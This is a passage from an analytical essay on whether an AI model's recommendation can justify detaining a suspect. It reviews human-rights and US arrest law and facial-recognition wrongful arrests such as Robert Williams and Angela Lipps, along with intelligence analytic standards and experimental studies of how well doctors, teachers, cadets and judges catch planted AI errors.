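Caputo makes a different argument for lighter review, which he calls "deference to audit". Courts would check whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. One audit can support many decisions, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. This is an attractive way to supervise a model that sorts benefit claims, because an auditor can find out which claims were valid. It works less well for suspected couriers, because the service may never learn who was one. Even a good audit would give only an error rate, but R. needs someone to check whether the recommendation in this file is wrong.

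### The legal minimum for an arrest

Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that most states have joined, prohibits arbitrary arrest and detention. A state may detain someone only on grounds and by procedures set by its law. It must tell the person why, bring anyone held on a criminal charge promptly before a judge, and let every detainee challenge the detention in court. The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads "arbitrary" to include unjust or unreasonable, so an arrest can comply with national law and still violate Article 9. The article does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

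The European Convention is more specific about arrests of criminal suspects, which require reasonable suspicion. The leading judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. the United Kingdom* (1990), considered the arrests of Bernard Fox and Maire Campbell in Belfast in February 1986. Police suspected them of gathering intelligence and working as couriers for the Provisional IRA, held them for about 44 hours and released them without charge. The law at the time let an officer arrest anyone he honestly suspected of being a terrorist, even if the suspicion was unreasonable.

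The British government told the Court that it had strong grounds for suspecting the pair but could not disclose them without endangering its sources. It pointed to their 1979 convictions for explosives offences and to police questioning about specific terrorist acts. The Court found a violation by four votes to three. It held that a government may keep its sources secret but must "furnish at least some facts or information" showing that the suspicion was reasonable. The seven-year-old convictions could reinforce a suspicion but could not be its only basis. The questioning showed that the officers sincerely suspected the pair, but not that their suspicion was reasonable.

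A model's "high confidence" would help a government little more than the officers' sincerity did, because the judges would still want to know what R. had done.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 5 of the Convention* (2025) summarises the later cases. Suspicion must rest on verifiable, objective evidence, and the authorities must make a genuine inquiry into the basic facts. What they find after an arrest may strengthen the original suspicion but can't replace it. In a 2025 ruling against Armenia, the Court found that police had no reasonable suspicion against a man they detained in a mass arrest without assessing his own conduct.

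*Akgün v. Turkey* (2021) is the case in the guide that most resembles detention based on an unexplained computer output. Turkey had detained a man because an official document listed him as a user of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the government associated with a banned organisation. The document didn't include the data behind that finding or describe what he had done with the app. The Court held that the document alone could not justify the detention.

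Cases about informants are also a useful comparison, since a service may be unable to question either an informant or a model properly. The Court held in *Labita v. Italy* that uncorroborated hearsay from one anonymous informant was not enough. In *O'Hara v. United Kingdom*, it accepted a suspicion based on several separate informants, as legalblog.ie's *Police Arrest [ECHR]* notes. Three summaries of the same messages by one model are closer to the single informant in *Labita*.

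In the United States an arrest requires probable cause, meaning reasonably trustworthy facts that would lead a sensible person to believe that the suspect had committed an offence. "Reasonable suspicion" is a weaker test in American law and allows only a brief stop. An American message reporting "reasonable suspicion" against R. could mislead a European officer, for whom those words describe grounds for an arrest.

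### Whether a model's flag can supply the suspicion

The US Border Patrol already uses cameras to record licence plates across much of the country and an algorithm to flag vehicles whose routes look unusual. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, describe agents passing tips about these vehicles to local police, who find a traffic violation and stop the car.

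In 2022 Texas deputies stopped Alek Schott at the Border Patrol's request. He had driven from Houston to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight, met a colleague and gone with her to a business meeting. Schott sued after the deputies held him by the road for more than an hour and searched his car. They found nothing, and one of them said, "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens."

It is unclear how well the flags work. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on licence plate patterns alone. Neither the 85% nor the deputy's "nine times out of 10" is a measured error rate, because the first is one man's recollection of cases he had picked himself and the second was a roadside remark.

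Supporters can argue that the law already accepts suspicion based on sources that nobody can question. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a trained dog's alert can provide probable cause to search a car if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests. No officer can explain how the dog reached its conclusion. A model with a good enough test record might deserve the same trust. One former official compared the Border Patrol's software to a more sophisticated version of agents' hunches about smugglers' routes.

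A sniffer dog responds to a smell from the car in front of it, and the officers can open the boot and find out at once whether it was right. The algorithm flags a pattern that many innocent drivers share, and detaining R. may not show whether the flag was right. The police could search R.'s luggage, find nothing, and still believe that R. had already delivered the package.

Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, fears that computer-generated suspicion will replace evidence altogether. He cites an immigration officer who testified that a raid had followed a lead from ELITE, the deportation-targeting tool, and that he didn't know what data its recommendations were based on. Laperruque also quotes Bennie Thompson, a senior member of Congress, who says immigration officials told his committee that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if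 the Mobile Fortify app identifies someone as a foreigner. Thompson's account is second-hand, but if it is right, the agency lets a match override better evidence.

An older Supreme Court case suggests a compromise. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), drug agents stopped a traveller who fitted their profile of a courier. He had paid cash for his ticket, was using a name that didn't match the one listed for his phone number, and had flown for 20 hours to spend two days in Miami. The Court upheld the stop because the agents could state those facts, and held that appearing in a profile didn't change the facts' value as evidence. A model could likewise direct an officer to facts that justify suspicion, but the officer would have to be able to state them without mentioning the model.

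American courts may rarely have to decide whether a flag alone would justify a stop, because a traffic violation gives the police a separate legal reason for it. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that members of Congress have challenged the program, and a letter from Senator Markey's office objects to the use of traffic violations as pretexts. Airport police could likewise use a fault in a visa as a pretext to detain R. The service should therefore assess its evidence before sending the message, since the officers who make the arrest may never need to defend that evidence.

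### Independent grounds, and their weak point

The independent grounds test applies the *Sokolow* principle. The reviewer removes the model's conclusion and judges the request on what remains. The request passes if R. has the same passport number as a person whom a reliable source saw delivering weapons, but fails if all that remains is a common name and four flights to the same city.

The weak point is evidence gathered only because the model had pointed to R. Face recognition software, for example, searches a huge collection of photographs for the face most like the suspect's, so whoever it returns will probably resemble the suspect, guilty or not. A detective who then compares the two faces and agrees that they look alike has mostly confirmed that the software can find similar faces.

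The same resemblance would be much stronger evidence if the name had come from a source other than the software. If one person in 1,000 resembles the suspect this closely, and an informant who had never seen the footage names such a person, the resemblance multiplies the odds of guilt by up to 1,000. The odds stay roughly the same if the software chose that person because of the resemblance.

To address this problem, the reviewer should count evidence found after a flag only if the model didn't use it to choose the person, and if it would probably have looked different had the person been innocent. Phone records that place R. at a weapons handover would count, but R.'s frequent flights would not if the model had searched for frequent flyers. Excluding all later evidence would solve the problem but would be far too strict. All investigations begin with some kind of lead, and such a rule would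 exclude a fingerprint match because a model had suggested whose prints to compare.

The reviewer also has to know about the searches that found nothing. If a service checks 20 unrelated facts about R., each with a 5% chance of looking suspicious by coincidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the file contains only the suspicious results, the case will seem much stronger than it is.

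Detroit adopted a rule of this kind after its police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. Face recognition had produced his name, and a security contractor who had seen only the shop's footage then picked him out of a photo lineup. Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving important facts out of the warrant application.

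Under the June 2024 settlement, police may not arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. Before holding the lineup, they also need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. This requirement matters because a witness may pick the person whom the software chose for looking like the culprit. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup". Police can still use a match as a lead for what an ACLU lawyer called "old-fashioned police work" in Fortune (2024).

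Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after Williams's arrest they had written a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. The settlement adds rules about the evidence, which apply only to Detroit and which a federal court can enforce for four years.

Another Detroit case suggests that the constitutional minimum may not provide the same protection. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Face recognition software had returned her as a possible match, and the victim had then picked her photo from a lineup. The ACLU (2024) argued in a court brief that an identification based solely on a face recognition result is inherently suggestive. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in August 2025 the judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the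 officer, ruling that her lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause. An arrest can therefore be lawful, or at least survive a legal challenge, even when the evidence would fail a careful independent grounds test.

### Angela Lipps

In 2025 a face match led police to jail a woman in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles away. Like R., she faced arrest by officers who had not investigated the case and were acting at the request of others who had never met her.

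The fraud took place around Fargo in April and May. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a suspect's fake identity card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures from the internet. It returned Angela Lipps as a possible match, and West Fargo passed the result to Fargo. The police chief later said that Fargo's detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also run the banks' surveillance photos, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*.

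A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photos, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). According to court documents described in eSecurity Planet's *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months*, detectives relied on her face, build and hairstyle. The software had already selected her for at least part of this resemblance.

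A prosecutor then reviewed the case and issued charges, and on 1 July a judge signed a warrant and authorised extradition. The chief, Dave Zibolski, defended this process in March 2026 by saying that both had found probable cause, according to Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*. There is no public sign that anyone who approved the arrest checked where Lipps had been during the frauds.

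Officers arrested her on 14 July, and she spent over three months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer. Some of that time may have been because Tennessee was also resolving alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter, according to her own complaint as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). In North Dakota, her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Fargo police first interviewed her on 19 December, and she left jail on 24 December, more than five months after her arrest.

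Lipps is suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million. In her complaint, she says the charges were based solely on the match and that she did not look like the woman in the video. Zibolski, who has since retired, told CNN that investigators had taken other steps "independent of AI", though it isn't clear what they were beyond the photo comparison. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

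Whatever the court decides, West Fargo's handling of the same match is a useful comparison. Police there had their own fraud case and charged nobody because they didn't have enough evidence. If Fargo's prosecutor had set aside the match and the resemblance, nothing else in the public accounts would have connected Lipps to North Dakota. A fresh reviewer would have asked whether she had ever been there.

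A reviewer needs access to the whole file, not only the documents that support the request, because the police sometimes already have evidence that should have stopped them. Officers in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon after a face match, though he lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant knew that a search of licence plate records had not placed Dillon's vehicles in the area on the days around the incident, and left this out of the application. If that is true, a magistrate could not have found the problem by reading the application, however carefully.

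These cases show that adding reviewers accomplishes little if everyone reads the same narrow file. We can't tell from them how often matches lead to wrongful arrests. The ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen known errors, but nobody knows how many correct arrests also began with a match.

### Directive 203 as a checklist

American intelligence agencies already have a written standard that a reviewer could use. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published as *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for analytical writing. The director approved it again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. Three of its subjects are particularly relevant to R.

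Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including possible deception, bias and out-of-date information. They must also explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. In R.'s case, the most important assumption is that the passenger and the person in the messages are the same. If they aren't, there is no case against R. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to base their descriptions of intelligence sources on the source documents and to explain any substantial change. If a model changed "an untested contact" to "a source" without explanation, that would break the rule.

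In the directive, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. The directive treats an analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement separately, and forbids combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence. An analyst might think it likely that R. is a courier but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one conversation. However, a paper from the National Intelligence University found that agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive never defined them. The reviewer should therefore ask what a "high confidence" label is based on.

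Analysts must identify and assess other plausible explanations, and name the signs that would distinguish them. For R., the main alternatives are a family visit and confusion with another passenger who has the same name.

The reviewer should answer these questions personally, because a language model can easily add an "Alternatives considered" paragraph that dismisses each alternative and makes the page appear to meet the standard. The directive excludes purely law enforcement information, so the checklist would be voluntary for a service that received R.'s name in a police file.

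### How sure the reviewer should be

The checklist helps the reviewer estimate how likely it is that R. is a courier, but not how likely it has to be. One way to set a threshold is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful detention, *M* the cost of a missed one, and *p* the probability that R. is a courier. Detaining R. has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Detention is the better choice only if

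*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrongful detention is nine times as bad as a missed detention, the threshold is 90%. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%.

The earlier figure of about 73% for R.'s case is below a 90% threshold, so the service should not send the request. The translation, the name match and the interpretation of the messages would each need to be about 96.5% reliable for the conclusion to reach 90%. As Directive 203 defines the terms, "likely" is always below 90% and "very likely" covers values both above and below it, so the reviewer would have to ask for a number.

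The threshold rises further if the service has a milder option. Suppose the foreign police could watch R. after landing, with little burden on R., and this would prevent 80% of the harm a courier might do. Only the remaining 20% can then justify detention. With *W* still nine times *M*, the threshold becomes 9/9.2, or about 98%.

The formula is useful because it forces a service to state how bad it thinks each mistake would be. It can't replace the law, partly because the service chooses those values itself. An official who fears a massacre might rate missing a courier as 99 times as bad as a wrongful detention. That would lower the threshold to 1%, and the service could justify detaining 99 innocent people to hold one courier. The legal minimum does not fall in this way, because in *Fox, Campbell and Hartley* the European Court allowed for the urgency of terrorist cases but held that urgency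 could not justify impairing the essence of the safeguard.

Courts also avoid turning their tests into percentages. The US Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause could not be reduced to a percentage. Reasonable suspicion in Europe requires evidence that someone *may* have committed an offence, so the test can be met when the probability of guilt is well below 90%. That standard is defensible for an arrest if a local judge will soon examine the evidence. A service that sends a secret detention request abroad can't count on such a hearing, so it should require stronger evidence than the legal minimum.

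A high probability can also fail to meet the legal test. Suppose a service knows that 95 of the 100 people on a charter flight belong to an armed group, but not which 95. Each passenger is 95% likely to be a member, which is above the threshold, yet the service knows only that each of them boarded the plane. Detaining all 100 would be the kind of mass arrest the European Court condemned in the Armenian case. Even certainty that R. carried a package would not be enough if carrying it was not a crime. The reviewer should therefore approve a request only if the facts about R. meet the legal test *and* the probability is above the threshold.

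## How well reviewers catch a model's errors

A fresh review of R.'s file would take two to four hours, and it protects R. only if the reviewers notice when the model is wrong. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which intelligence officers review a language model's request to detain someone. The nearest evidence comes from doctors, teachers, judges and army cadets, some of whom received advice that researchers had made wrong on purpose. The results vary widely. In one set of studies, people overruled wrong advice about a fifth of the time, while in another they rarely changed their own answer to match it.

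### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

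The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap understates the harm from each error, because only three of the six cases in the flawed-advice group contained one. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Some doctors may not have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have done better without it.

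The officer reviewing R.'s file is in a similar position, with a written case, a confident recommendation and limited time. But the doctors had an advantage because they had treated real patients and often learned whether a diagnosis was right, while an intelligence service may never find out who was a courier.

A second study tested attaching sources to the model's answer, which many services would regard as a safeguard. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease and showed them answers containing errors the model itself had made. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports, judged whether the passages supported it, and gave a final answer.

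After seeing the model's advice, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%).

In those 48 decisions, the physicians resisted the model's wrong answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the cited passages supported it, but only 8 times out of 23 when at least one passage seemed to. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the misleading citations at random, so the second group may have contained harder questions. The result still matters for a reasoned review, which depends on checking the cited sources. A real message that seems to support a wrong claim about R. could make the officer more likely to approve the request.

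The 64.6% figure may also be too optimistic for R.'s case. It covers only physicians who had already worked out the right answer, while a deciding officer who opens the file for the first time has not yet formed an answer.

### Puzzles and exam marks

People without professional training do worse. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave volunteers reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Across more than 9,500 trials, the 1,372 participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, as Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Volunteers have little reason to care about a puzzle, so these results are probably a poor guide to how an officer would act when the decision could send someone to prison. But they show how readily people accept wrong answers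 when little depends on them, and a routine assessment may feel similarly unimportant to the officer approving it.

A grading experiment suggests that the direction of an error affects how well reviewers catch it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the proposal too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too generous. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the other half that an AI had.

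Teachers corrected the lenient mark about equally well regardless of who they thought had proposed it. With the harsh mark, their final marks were 22% further from the fair one when they thought an AI had proposed it. Teachers who considered the AI competent were more inclined to let the low mark stand. This is the more worrying direction for R because a mistaken detention request is a harsh error. However, the difference was only about 0.3 of a mark, and a teacher can compromise on a 6 or 7, while the deciding officer has to say yes or no.

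### Judges, benefits officers and cadets

One legal study is a reason not to assume that human judgement is better. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that other researchers had set for 61 American federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law should govern an invented car accident, and the experimenters varied which side seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 always reached the result that the experiment defined as legally correct, and the judges did so significantly less often. If a judge had reviewed GPT-5's answers, any change to the outcome would have been a mistake. But the experiment supplied the facts of the accident, whereas the main question in R.'s file is whether the facts are true.

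Other models have done much worse on law. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* They found that the chatbots often applied rules that had since been amended while rating their certainty at 9 or 10 out of 10, so a reviewer who trusted those ratings would have had no warning of the errors. On the study's measure of such high-confidence errors, ChatGPT scored 6.7% and Meta AI 31.7%.

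Pakistan's courts have tried a model on real cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive an assistant called JudgeGPT with training designed for it, JudgeGPT with only general training, or general training alone. At the median level of exposure, districts whose judges had JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. This is encouraging evidence about productivity, but the researchers planted no errors, and appeals are a weak measure of how many mistakes the judges caught. Appeals can't measure mistakes in R.'s case at all, because R. can't appeal a request nobody has disclosed. Most judges also did not use the model to decide verdicts. About a fifth of requests asked it to evaluate decisions or draft reasoning on its own, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani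 judges clear massive backlogs*.

Officials' own opinion of a tool isn't enough to show that it helps. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. The model read the worker's and employer's accounts, picked out disagreements and drafted questions to resolve them. The officials who used it liked it, and their questions were much better than those in old case files. But colleagues who worked without the model in the same trial did just as well and just as quickly. If the researchers had compared the results only with the old files, they would have credited the model with an improvement it didn't cause. An intelligence service could make the same mistake by comparing reviewed AI assessments only with last year's paperwork.

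There is very little experimental evidence from intelligence analysis itself. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The argument comes from people who know the work, but the article doesn't measure how often analysts make this mistake.

The experiment closest to national security work is an aircraft identification task reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 young, university-educated civilians who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a picture of a plane and decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI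 or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

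They also report that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds and a four in nine chance of AI advice in each, which comes to about 524 trials, and the analysis covers 516. The same method of counting makes the 8% figure too low, because a cadet who was wrong before receiving wrong advice had nothing to change either.

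Distrusting a system when it is right can still cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian plane. A rule requiring human review of a recommendation to detain would not prevent the equivalent mistake, in which the model finds nothing against R. and an officer sends the detention request anyway.

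The cadets identifying wing shapes had a guide showing the right answer, and they could compare it with the picture in seconds. But an officer reviewing an intelligence file may need a linguist and another agency's records to check whether the R. in the booking is the same person as the R. in the messages.

### Earlier research

Psychologists began studying this problem with much simpler machines. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though other instruments contradicted them.

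Researchers call the first kind of mistake an error of omission, such as never looking for the relative's joke because the page doesn't mention it. They call the second an error of commission, such as approving the request because the page calls R. a courier. Most recent trials measure only errors of commission, so they miss much of what a fresh review is supposed to catch.

Not every study has found automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 participants) and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

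In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more careful. The null result on automation bias means only that the study did not find people trusting an algorithm more than a human expert. A reviewer who trusts both equally could still follow a wrong recommendation to detain R.

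Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The civilians in the West Point study are a subset of this sample.

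Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three recent medical trials, in which doctors using a model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

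The experiments that seem to count against human review as models improve mostly measured how often one combined answer was right. Requiring the officer and the model to agree, as in the earlier example, cut wrongful detentions from 3 to 0.3 among 100 innocent people, but only if their mistakes were unrelated. Automation bias makes their mistakes related. If officers accept 35% of wrong recommendations, as the skin specialists roughly did, about 1 of the 100 innocent people is detained. That is still a third of the original number, but more than three times the 0.3 calculated for unrelated mistakes.

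### Spanish police, Israeli officers and a hospital trial

Field studies can show how often officials depart from a recommendation, but researchers usually can't tell which recommendations were wrong, as they can in experiments. Spain's VioGén system uses a police questionnaire to score the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again, and the score affects how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the automatic score, but the *External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022) found that they kept it in about 95% of cases.

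A 95% acceptance rate could mean that officers rarely thought about the score, or that the score was usually reasonable. Telling which would require knowing how often officers kept a score they should have changed. VioGén also differs from the detention case because it is a statistical formula, and the officer filling in its questionnaire has often met the woman concerned, while the officer deciding on detention has never met R.

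The best-known report of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article in +972 Magazine, described an Israeli system that rated how likely Palestinians were to be militants. Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers and reported that early in the war, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

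The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also say the report of reviews lasting seconds was "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, careful reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the standard they applied would still have allowed too many mistakes.

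There is some reassuring field evidence from medicine. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot prepared material for doctors before they saw patients. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had worked without the chatbot, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. They also saw the patients in person, which is probably the best protection against a wrong summary but isn't possible for a reviewer of R.'s file.

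### What makes reviewers better or worse

Experience helps reviewers catch a model's errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Every group rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for the most experienced.

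Comfort with technology is different from experience with the task. In the grading experiment, younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers deferred to the AI most. West Point's training may explain why cadets did better than civilians. But the cadets also knew more about AI, all attended one American academy and took the test three years after the civilians, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

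The effect of time is harder to assess. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a version of the puzzle experiment in which half of 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy fell, but people relied heavily on the assistant with or without the limit. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still accepted planted errors. Extra time therefore seems to help only if reviewers use it to check something.

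Whether reviewers check a model's output depends partly on the effort involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Workload probably has a similar effect, since an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained automation bias largely by how people divide their attention. An officer with 30 files to finish will give the most attention to those without a ready answer.

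Rewards and feedback can counteract this. In a third version of the puzzle experiment, PsyPost reports, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The rejection rate for faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. The study changed both at once, so it can't show which one worked. An officer reviewing real requests also seldom gets such feedback.

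A more accurate model can make reviewers more likely to miss its errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made this mistake more often with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from language models, raises the same concern.

The findings on explanations conflict. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. Those who saw only the model's diagnosis were 5 points more accurate, a difference that could have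 been due to chance.

A third group saw a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. When the top diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, these radiologists adopted that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two formats. The list misled people most, even though it resembles the careful thinking that Directive 203 asks of analysts.

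Step-by-step reasoning may not account for all of the improvement, because GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned that way. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. Other studies are less favourable to explanations. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased recommendations, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

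These results may differ because only some explanations make the AI's answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A radiologist, for example, can look at the spot on the scan that an explanation refers to and see whether anything is there. But an officer who can't read the language of R.'s messages can't check an explanation that R. "uses coded language typical of couriers". A link to the message with a linguist's translation would give the officer something to check.

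Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to notice, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it reviewed had tested directly. Researchers could test it directly by giving reviewers the same wrong claim in polished and clumsy prose and comparing how often they reject each version.

Specific warnings can help reviewers catch a model's errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Doctors scored 7.6 points higher if they saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings, which may work less well on intercepted slang because all of the models could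 misread it in the same way. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which a more general warning somewhat reduced the bias that non-experts picked up from a faulty AI.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its advice. The effect isn't always large. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better than those using conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The skin specialists had all committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong. Deciding first at least leaves a record of what the reviewer thought.

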